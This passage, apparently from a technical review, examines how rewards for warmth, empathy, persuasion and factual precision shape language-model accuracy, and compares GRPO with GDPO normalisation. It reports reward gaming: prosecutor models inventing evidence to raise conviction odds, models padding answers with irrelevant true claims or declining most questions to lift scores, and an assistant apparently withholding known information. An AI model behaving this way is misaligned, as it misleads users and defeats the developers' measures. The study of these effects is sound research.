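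Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as much material, making one pass through 15,870 conversations while the Oxford team made two passes through 1,617. Their learning rate was double the one the Oxford team used for its open models, which made each update larger. Distribution shift could do more harm under these conditions, so the size of their accuracy loss doesn't show how much of the Oxford result distribution shift explains.

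The small Llama was the only model that both studies trained. It was also the model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford study, and the Oxford team didn't train a cold version of it. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned no model larger than about eight billion parameters. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with the possibility that fine-tuning damages small models in general, while warmth itself makes larger models less accurate.

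They also scored answers differently. They turned TruthfulQA into a choice between two options, kept MedQA as multiple choice, and gave credit on TriviaQA only when the answer matched the reference text. Multiple choice can miss errors, because a warm model might pick the right option but soften the same fact until it is unrecognizable when writing to a worried parent. Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because it is chatty.

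The tests of agreement with users have even less in common. The Oxford team asked factual questions that included a wrong answer from the user. Shi and colleagues asked about philosophy, politics and language research, where a user's opinion often can't be marked right or wrong. Shi's models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before fine-tuning, so training for warmth could not have raised that rate much.

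Shi and colleagues built a separate benchmark for emotional messages, EMOFACT, by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 existing questions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek on it before and after training on the smaller dataset. Emotional messages often lowered medical reasoning scores. The original Llama fell from 43% to 29%, sometimes because it referred the user to crisis services without answering the question. But the warm models didn't consistently lose more accuracy than the original ones, so the test did not reproduce the Oxford team's finding about emotional users. It was a weak test of that finding, because these warm models had kept most of their accuracy after training.

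A model's warmth is also hard to measure. The Oxford team used a score based on whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues compared this score with human ratings of about a thousand cases. When people found one of two replies more empathetic, that reply had the higher score only 31% of the time, mostly because short, neutral replies scored higher than longer, empathetic ones. They therefore trained four evaluators on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings. The best matched human judgments 78% of the time overall, but none did better than 61% when the two replies were of similar length. The Oxford team's warm models wrote shorter answers, so some of their measured warmth could be due to brevity. However, people separately rated those models' answers as warmer, so the training evidently worked to some extent.

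A fairly simple experiment would decide between the two explanations. It would repeat the Oxford study with the same models, conversations and settings, and add versions trained on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten without changing their tone. The models would answer in free text, including to users who are sad or mistaken. If the neutral models made as many errors as the warm ones, the cause would be fine-tuning itself, but if they did as well as the original models, the cause would be warmth.

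### Rewarding empathy

In a small reinforcement learning experiment, Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 prompts in which people describe emotional situations. Another language model gave each answer three ratings, for showing an understanding of the user's feelings, expressing warmth and meeting the user's unspoken needs. The main reward was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The reward also included a penalty for very long answers and, at half weight, a rating of general quality that covered clarity, objectivity and accuracy.

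After 500 training steps, the empathy rating on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. The score on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. Scores on TruthfulQA and GSM8K didn't change, and the score on MedQA rose by two points.

This is the most direct test of the question, but it is weak evidence, in part because it was one run of one model. The drop on MASK was seven or eight answers out of 125, and the drop on TriviaQA could be partly due to wording, because answers had to match exactly to count as correct.

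The reward included accuracy, but only as a judge's impression that nobody checked against a known answer. The training prompts also gave the judge few factual claims to rate, because a reply to a message about a painful break-up seldom needs a checkable fact. The experiment therefore doesn't show how training a model on a reward that combined empathy with verified accuracy would affect it.

Other empathy experiments found almost no harm, but they measured different things. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had one language model play a user with a personal problem and rewarded the model being trained based on how the simulated user felt at the end. The same kind of Qwen model went from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a test of emotional support. Its maths score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement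 Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four models, whose coding scores rose by 5.8 points on average while their maths scores were essentially unchanged.

Neither set of results includes factual questions. In the Oxford study, maths scores also held up while the models got more facts wrong, so neither set shows that empathy rewards leave factual accuracy intact.

### Rewarding persuasion

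The clearest damage from a narrow reward appears in experiments on persuasion. Persuasiveness describes an effect on the listener, so it isn't quite a style in the sense that warmth is, but a reward for it can also leave out accuracy.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. In some conditions, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, a form of best-of-n sampling. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. It also led them to make more factual claims, which tended to persuade people. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

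Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The model argues from a fixed list of evidence. Another language model plays a juror and outputs the probability that it would convict. The reward is the change in that probability over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

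When a juror started at 10%, GRPO increased the average shift from 49 to 86 points for a four-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 points for an eight-billion-parameter model. The models invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 steps. They also made more things up in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

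The team looked for the cause by comparing arguments within the same trial, which is close to what the covariance rule requires. After adjusting for the model and its instructions, they found that false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of conviction, though logical argument was also associated with it. The reward didn't distinguish between these tactics, so training could increase whichever were easiest for the policy to use.

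The same language model played the juror and identified the invented evidence, so its errors could affect both the reward and the count of inventions. The increase is still far larger than any in the empathy experiments, perhaps because a prosecutor with weak evidence can gain a lot by inventing another witness, while comforting a friend seldom requires inventing a fact.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones, even when they weren't playing the prosecutor. Training on persuasion apparently made these models worse at telling what was in the evidence, as well as more willing to go beyond it. In the simulated shop described earlier, by contrast, the assistant seemed to keep the right information but stop reporting it.

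## Rewarding factual accuracy directly, and what that reward misses

If training lowers accuracy because the reward leaves it out, developers can try adding it to the reward. In the empathy experiment above, accuracy counted only as part of a judge's general impression. A factuality reward is instead based on looking up an answer's claims. A policy can raise this score by being more accurate, but also by writing less or by including true but irrelevant statements.

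### How an answer becomes a precision score

Most factuality rewards for long answers follow the same steps. A language model splits the answer into single claims, a search tool finds passages about each claim, and a language model checks whether the passages support it. The score is factual precision, S/T, where T is the number of claims and S is the number supported.

The sympathetic opening of the polished honey answer contains nothing to check. Suppose the rest makes four claims: that a regular bedtime routine helps babies sleep, that warm drinks soothe a cough, that honey can ease a cough, and that pasteurised honey carries no risk of botulism. If the search supports the first three, precision is 75%. The pasteurisation claim counts as much as the bedtime claim, although only the pasteurisation claim could put a child in hospital. If the same error were the only one in an answer with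 20 claims, it would lower precision by five percentage points.

FActScore, which scored the biographies in *FLAME*, is suited only to biographies. VeriScore, a newer tool, covers more topics. It extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against Google results. The original version of VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds, fast enough for reinforcement learning.

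These scores are rough. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two team members labeled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it often marks a claim as unsupported when the evidence supports it. The scores also depend on the choice of evidence. Precision fell by about 20 points when the researchers checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web. A reward built this way will discourage some true statements because they are poorly documented.

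### Short answers and padded answers

If an answer has precision P, adding a claim with probability q of being supported raises its expected precision only if q is greater than P. Cutting the least certain claim therefore raises expected precision whenever the claims differ in certainty, and the safest way to score 100% is to make one claim that is almost sure to be true, such as "Bees make honey."

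Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw something like this in the first stage of their training. They had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each of about 3,000 factual questions, reasoning before each answer, then used SFT to train it on the most precise answer to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

For the reinforcement learning stage, they designed a reward with three parts:

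$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu \cdot [\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}]$$

The first part is precision, the second is a bonus for detail, and the third represents relevance and general quality. The bracket is worth 1 or 0, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1. The researchers added 1 to the first denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Amatya and colleagues point out that this also makes a longer answer score higher at the same precision. For example, one supported claim out of one earns 0.5, while nine out of nine earn 0.9.

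Here are three invented answers to the honey question. The padded one repeats the full answer and adds 20 true facts about beekeeping.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | S/(T+1) | With a detail bonus, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Full answer | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| Padded answer | 38 of 40 | 95% | 0.93 | 1.29 |

The single fact scores highest on plain precision. The padded answer scores highest in the last two columns. It also has higher precision than the full answer, because facts about beekeeping are easier to get right than advice about a sick baby.

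A relevance term worth 0.1 can stop padding only if padding gains less than that. Under the precision term alone, padding adds 0.07 to the reward, less than the 0.1 lost without the judge's approval. With the detail bonus at λ = 0.1, padding adds 0.14, so it increases the total reward even if the judge disapproves.

### What the ablation found

The team trained the model on several combinations of the three terms and tested each version on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original Llama's.

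| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, light detail bonus | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, light detail bonus | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

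Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points. Answers also contained more supported claims, perhaps partly because of the extra 1 in the denominator. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the original model's answers. Adding the light detail bonus improved the factuality figures further but made the answers worse. The researchers found correct general statements in them that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked the model about a man named Leon Wildes. It wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed facts about immigration law.

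With the relevance term, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate increased to 54.4%. With the heavy detail bonus, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%, which suggests the padding had returned. Anyone who adds rewards together has to decide how to weight them, a problem covered in the next section.

Nearly half of the 23.1 points came from the SFT stage. DPO, with pairs of answers chosen for their difference in precision, matched the full method's precision at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The relevance term is therefore a more distinctive achievement than the gain in precision. No person checked any of these results. The team used different language models for training and testing, which reduces the risk that the policy merely learned one judge's quirks. But both training and testing relied on VeriScore's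 way of counting claims, which gives irrelevant claims full credit.

### Five methods under one test

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others.

| Method | What it encourages | Training |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precise answers to factual requests, helpful answers to others | SFT, partly on the model's own answers, then DPO |
| FactAlign | Answers and single sentences that pass a factuality check | KTO, a relative of DPO that uses good and bad labels instead of pairs |
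| KnowRL | Correct short answers, or admitting ignorance, with supported reasoning | SFT, then GRPO |
| FactGRPO | The three-part reward above | SFT, then a variant of GRPO |
| FAITH | Answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | SFT, then PPO |

They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. Lin and colleagues had proposed FLAME as a remedy after finding that ordinary preference training made biographies less precise. In the new experiment, ordinary DPO also lowered the precision of a 70-billion-parameter model's biographies, from 53.9% to 51.6%. FLAME reached 54.2%, though its lead over ordinary training was less than half the published one. But a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The team had to find substitutes for FLAME's unreleased reward models, which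 may explain some of that gap.

In a paired test, FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. When the team trained a smaller model itself, without the general-purpose preference data in the original recipe, the combined score for precision and detail fell.

KnowRL's result shows how a factuality score can mislead. The method gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. An attempt with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining gives a higher expected score when p is below two thirds. The released model's published gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, reproduced. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but it declined 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

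The researchers then trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with all five methods and gave every version the same tests. The last column below shows the share of SimpleQA questions that each version answered incorrectly.

| Method | Precision, biographies | Supported claims per biography | TruthfulQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 35.1% | 12.0 | 41.6% | 15.4% |
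| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 42.4% | 11.7% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 43.5% | 15.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 40.3% | 14.6% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 23.1% | 53.4% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 17.0% | 95.1% |

No method gave a substantial improvement. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it answered in about three words, compared with 274 for the original model. After the researchers discarded irrelevant claims, FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant lead on a combined measure of precision and detail, but the lead is no longer significant if they expect 23 claims in a biography instead of 20.

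Both large losses on TruthfulQA were already there after SFT, before any reward was applied, so they aren't evidence that factuality rewards backfire. FactGRPO's version got 23.6% of the questions right after SFT and 23.1% at the end of training. Its many extra wrong answers on SimpleQA also date from SFT. Its accuracy on that test rose from 3.4% to 5.2% because it declined to answer half as often, so accuracy alone would not have shown the extra errors.

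FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. When the team asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, an early version of the model had no information about him, described what garden designers do, and earned 0.93 for factuality. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but that is at the bottom of the range for the methods that answer at length. Removing them lowered precision on biographies by four points for FactGRPO and seven for the original model. On general factual requests, precision fell by 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the original model. A model could clearly exploit this reward by padding its answers, but this run shows at most a slight increase in padding.

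The study may not show more because its training was so limited. The team ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights. In the original setting, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, against published gains of roughly 20. The researchers acknowledge that a run this short doesn't test the method itself. They also trained each method only once, with some substituted parts, and the reward stage barely changed the models. So the study is good evidence that these methods are fragile and that their published scores can't be compared, but much weaker evidence of what a factuality reward does when training changes a model substantially.

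### Paying only for answers with no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had more success with a precision reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, they compared a reward based on VeriScore with their own method, which scores an answer 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a general test of helpfulness scored by a language model.

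| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| A judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding the share of supported claims can raise measured precision. It cut false claims by 21 points but made the answers less helpful, as in the earlier ablation. The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors further and kept the answers almost as helpful as before. Biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

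This comparison probably makes the all-or-nothing reward look better than it should. By the team's description, the rival reward lacked the relevance term that restored the win rate for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The team also had a rule to stop training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The model trained on the share of supported claims had lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so either the rule didn't apply to it or the team reported a checkpoint past the limit. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same reward lowered AlpacaEval by only about three points.

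The optimal policy from the first section helps explain why an all-or-nothing reward can work well on short questions. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The team set β at 0.001 for the larger model, which makes the factor for a rewarded answer so large that the probability of unrewarded answers falls to almost zero. Correct answers and admissions of ignorance both earn 1, so they keep their starting proportions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers it wrongly 30% of the time, and declines the other 10%. The optimal policy answers correctly 86% of the time and declines 14% of the time. If the model never answers a second question correctly but declines it 10% of the time, the optimal policy always declines that question.

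Out of 100 questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the original model got about 20 right and 71 wrong. The trained model got 18 right and 27 wrong, and declined to answer the other 55. Both models did equally well when told to give their best guess, so training hadn't erased the facts.

An all-or-nothing reward for accuracy strongly favors short answers, and the KL penalty has to counteract this. If each claim is independently right 95% of the time, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with fifty claims only 8% of the time. In one comparison, a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, while β = 0.003 prevented this. The two values have almost the same theoretical optimum, so the difference must arise during training, before the model reaches that optimum. The larger model was trained at β = 0.001 without this problem, so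 a developer can't assume that a setting that is safe for one model is safe for another.

The reward also penalizes a claim only if a retrieved document contradicts it, so a false claim that no document mentions goes unpenalized. The team reduced this risk by dropping training questions for which it found fewer than three web pages, but that probably excludes many of the obscure subjects on which models invent most. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the model drifted towards true but less relevant statements. Judging the whole answer at once seems to have helped, because the model can't earn partial credit by adding safe claims.

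### Correcting the preference data

A developer can also build accuracy into the comparisons. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called F-DPO, which starts from the Skywork preference data. The team used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated, and added answers with planted errors. If the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. If labelers had chosen the polished honey answer over the plain one, the swap would make the plain one preferred.

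F-DPO also changes how hard training pushes. Let m be the logarithm of how much the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown since training began. The method minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. Ordinary DPO has no λ term, and its push on a pair fades as m grows. With λ at 100, the setting the team used, the push on a pair that differs in factuality fades only as m approaches 100. Pairs in which both answers are factual, or both hallucinated, train as usual.

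The team tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and counted an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10. These are the hallucination rates for five of the models.

| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
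| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

The smaller Gemma ended up worse than it started, although Chaduvula and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping and the λ term each lowered the rate from ordinary DPO's 8.0% to between 3% and 4% when used alone, and to 0.8% when used together.

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, but this result may overstate how much general preference training harms accuracy. The team had rebalanced the data across the combinations of factual and hallucinated answers. If that increased the share of pairs whose preferred answer was hallucinated, this baseline would harm accuracy more than training on ordinary preference data does.

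GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training labels and scored the results, so a model trained this way could learn to avoid the errors GPT-4o-mini detects and keep making the ones it misses. This is less worrying because its scores correlated strongly with human scores (0.8) on a sample. The training also raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

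### Rewarding only a correct final answer

For maths, code and questions with a short known answer, developers can skip the claim-checking and give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing is the better choice however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses w points and declining still earns 0, answering is better only when p is above w/(1 + w), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

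A correctness reward also gives the model no reason to be calibrated, because an answer gets the same reward whether the model claims to be 30% or 99% sure. When a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it states with 70% confidence are right. One way to reward calibration is the Brier score, which has long been used to grade weather forecasts. The model states a confidence c, and the reward subtracts (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.57 if the model claims 90% and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it claims 30%. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its average reward after the penalty is p², so it still gets more reward for being right more often. But the penalty applies only to the stated number, not to the tone of the sentences around it.

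Evidence on whether correctness rewards increase hallucination comes mostly from comparing finished models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two reasoning models from early 2025, whose developers had used reinforcement learning mainly for maths and code. On long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Qwen's QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for its counterpart. GPT-4o rated the reasoning model's answer as better 55% of the time for DeepSeek and 68% for Qwen, so a developer who measured only general quality would have seen an improvement.

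Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found the same pattern for DeepSeek on three other tests. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers fell from 53.0% to 45.2%. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three. Several of the other reasoning models they tested had learned by imitating R1's output, without any reward. One test requires choosing the correct answer from two, so guessing would give 50%, yet QwQ scored 30% and one small model trained to imitate R1 scored 12%. Scores so far below chance probably reflect unusable output as well as factual errors. These pairs of models differ in many ways besides the reward, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect.

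Li and Ng also offer a theory. When correct answers are rare, most samples get no reward and the updates become noisy. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the variance of the update divided by its squared average is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 50% and 99 at p = 1%. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal, because every sample scores zero. Both points explain why training might fail to correct a false answer, but not why a model would become less truthful. Their remaining argument is that the policy has to keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and some of those answers will be false. This could explain a decline in truthfulness, but Li and Ng assume that training needs this variety and don't show that it raises the number of false statements.

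A correctness reward does not measure style. If every sampled answer to a question is right, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so training does not favour a considerate answer over a curt one. If only some are right, style shifts towards whatever style the correct answers happen to have. FAITH's three-word biographies came from SFT on short reference answers, and the later reward, which judged agreement with those references, did not lengthen them.

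The reasoning before a correct final answer can also contain false statements. Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO, uses a program to compare each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence. If an answer has an advantage of +1.4 but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get −1.4 instead. If an answer has a negative advantage, the tokens in its supported sentences get a positive one. This avoids the problem noted in the first section, that basic GRPO gives a false sentence and a kind opening the same advantage.

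Li and Ng trained with FSPO on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with Wikipedia passages. With Qwen2.5-7B, truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. FSPO also did better than rewarding correctness alone or adding the factuality score to the correctness reward. The method needs evidence for each factual question, and it makes a supported sentence in a wrong answer more probable even if the sentence is irrelevant, which could again encourage padding. That doesn't seem to have happened, since answers stayed about as long as under ordinary GRPO.

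## Adding several rewards together

The three-part factuality reward in the previous section is a weighted sum, which is the usual way to train on several goals at once. The developer multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results into one number:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Training then works as it does with a single reward. The weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of 1, an answer that loses a point of accuracy still gets a higher total if it gains more than three points of warmth. Including accuracy in the sum penalizes errors but doesn't rule them out.

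### How much weight accuracy needs

In the earlier honey example with four answers, the style reward gave 1 point to the polished, correct answer and 2 to the showy, wrong one. Suppose a fact-checker adds w points to every correct answer. The polished, correct answer now scores 1 + w, while the showy, wrong one still scores 2. Under strong optimisation, the policy ends up giving only the top-scoring answers, so w must exceed 1, the style gap between the two, for the correct answer to replace the wrong one. The table shows the share of correct answers under the best policy as optimisation pressure grows.

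| Weight on correctness | 1/β = 0 | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 3 | 1/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 58% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 85% | 96% | 99.9% |

With a weight of 0.5, accuracy rises from 50% to 67% at moderate pressure, but almost every answer becomes false as pressure increases further.

The safe weight w depends on the most rewarding wrong answer the policy can find. If the policy finds a wrong answer worth 5 style points during training, w has to exceed 4. A developer can't determine the safe weight from the starting model's answers, because that model may almost never give this wrong answer.

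Capping the style reward avoids the problem. If an answer gets between 0 and 1 point for style and more than 1 point for being correct, every correct answer outscores every wrong one. This guarantee depends on the checker, though, because a wrong answer that the checker accepts also gets the correctness points.

A large weight on accuracy does not reduce polish in this example, because all correct answers get the same extra points and differences in style still determine which of them scores highest. But when accuracy is measured by degree, as the share of claims that are supported, a large weight can let a policy raise its total reward by giving the very short or padded answers described in the previous section.

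### The best achievable trade-offs

A policy is on the Pareto front if no other achievable policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Always giving the polished, correct answer is on the front. Always giving the showy, wrong answer is also on it, because no other answer has as much style. Always giving the plain, correct answer is not, because the polished one is just as accurate and has more style.

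A policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is always on the Pareto front, because any policy that did at least as well on every objective and better on one would have a higher sum. The front includes a policy that gives only false answers, so this is a weak guarantee.

The weights determine which point on the front training reaches, but they can give poor control over the result. Without a KL penalty, every w below 1 leads to the showy, wrong answer and every w above 1 leads to the polished, correct one, so raising w from 0 to 0.9 has no effect. The KL penalty smooths this jump but doesn't remove it.

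Nobody can compute the true front for a real language model, so researchers draw one from the models they have trained. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) plotted how many problems coding models of four sizes solved against how often their working programs ran faster than a reference solution. At one end of the front, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 24% of the problems and beat the reference speed 51% of the time, while at the other end a model with half a billion parameters solved 4% and beat it 68% of the time. Speed counts only for programs that pass every test, so the small model's 68% comes from at most nine of the 228 problems, and those were probably easy ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model has to solve fewer problems to write faster programs.

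### What GRPO loses when it normalises the sum

The standard practice in GRPO is to add several rewards together and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) showed that this loses information.

Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is either 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the formula in the first section gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the better answer now scores higher on both rewards instead of just one. (The paper's figure is 0.71 instead of 1 because it computes the standard deviation slightly differently.) Training favors the better answer in both cases, but the advantages don't reflect the larger difference in the second.

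With more answers, an answer's advantage in GRPO also depends only on the sum of its rewards, provided the competing answers are held fixed. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on captioning images, proves this for scores that can take any value. An accurate but curt reply and a false but kind one therefore get the same advantage whenever their totals match.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the weights. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the accuracy reward is the same for all of them and only the style reward varies. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, a style reward with a weight of 0.01 then affects training on that question as much as one with a weight of 1.

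Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

In the example with two answers, the summed advantages are ±1 when the better answer scores higher on one reward and ±2 when it scores higher on both. A last step rescales these sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

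Here are four invented answers to the honey question, with equal weights and before the last step.

| Answer | Accurate | Kind | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, curt | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, kind | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, kind, different wording | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, curt | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO scores the correct answer and the kind, wrong ones equally. GDPO scores the correct one higher, but only because accuracy was rarer than kindness in this group. If two answers had been accurate and only one kind, the kind, wrong answer would have scored higher by the same margin. Normalising each reward separately favours whichever success is rarer in the group, and on many questions that won't be accuracy.

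In one example, Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three answers that each have a total reward of 1, where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. But with equal weights, GDPO gives all three answers advantages of zero, as GRPO does, because each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards and the normalised values therefore cancel.

### How well GDPO works

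The main tests covered tool calling, mathematics and code. For tool calling, the researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps to call outside programs with the right arguments. One reward scored the correctness of the call from −3 to 3, and another was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if it didn't. Averaged over five training runs, the smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The larger model (3 billion) reached 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. Training with GDPO also produced the right format more often.

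Some of this gain may come from how the rewards are weighted rather than from the information that GDPO preserves. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so it dominated GRPO's sum. GDPO puts the two on the same scale, which in effect raises the weight on format. A GRPO run with a larger format reward would show how much of the gain comes from the weighting.

In the mathematics test, a response earned 1 point for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students.

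| Model | | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. Yet every trained model ended less accurate than it started, even though correctness made up half of the reward. The other half rewarded brevity, and hard problems often need long reasoning. On four other sets of problems, accuracy mostly rose under both methods. GDPO was more accurate on all four for the smallest model, but for the two larger models the methods were usually within a point of each other, and GRPO sometimes led.

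Models trained to write code with three rewards, for passing tests, staying within a length limit and not crashing, solved about as many problems with GDPO as with GRPO. But those trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often and wrote fewer programs with bugs.

### Turning down the easier reward

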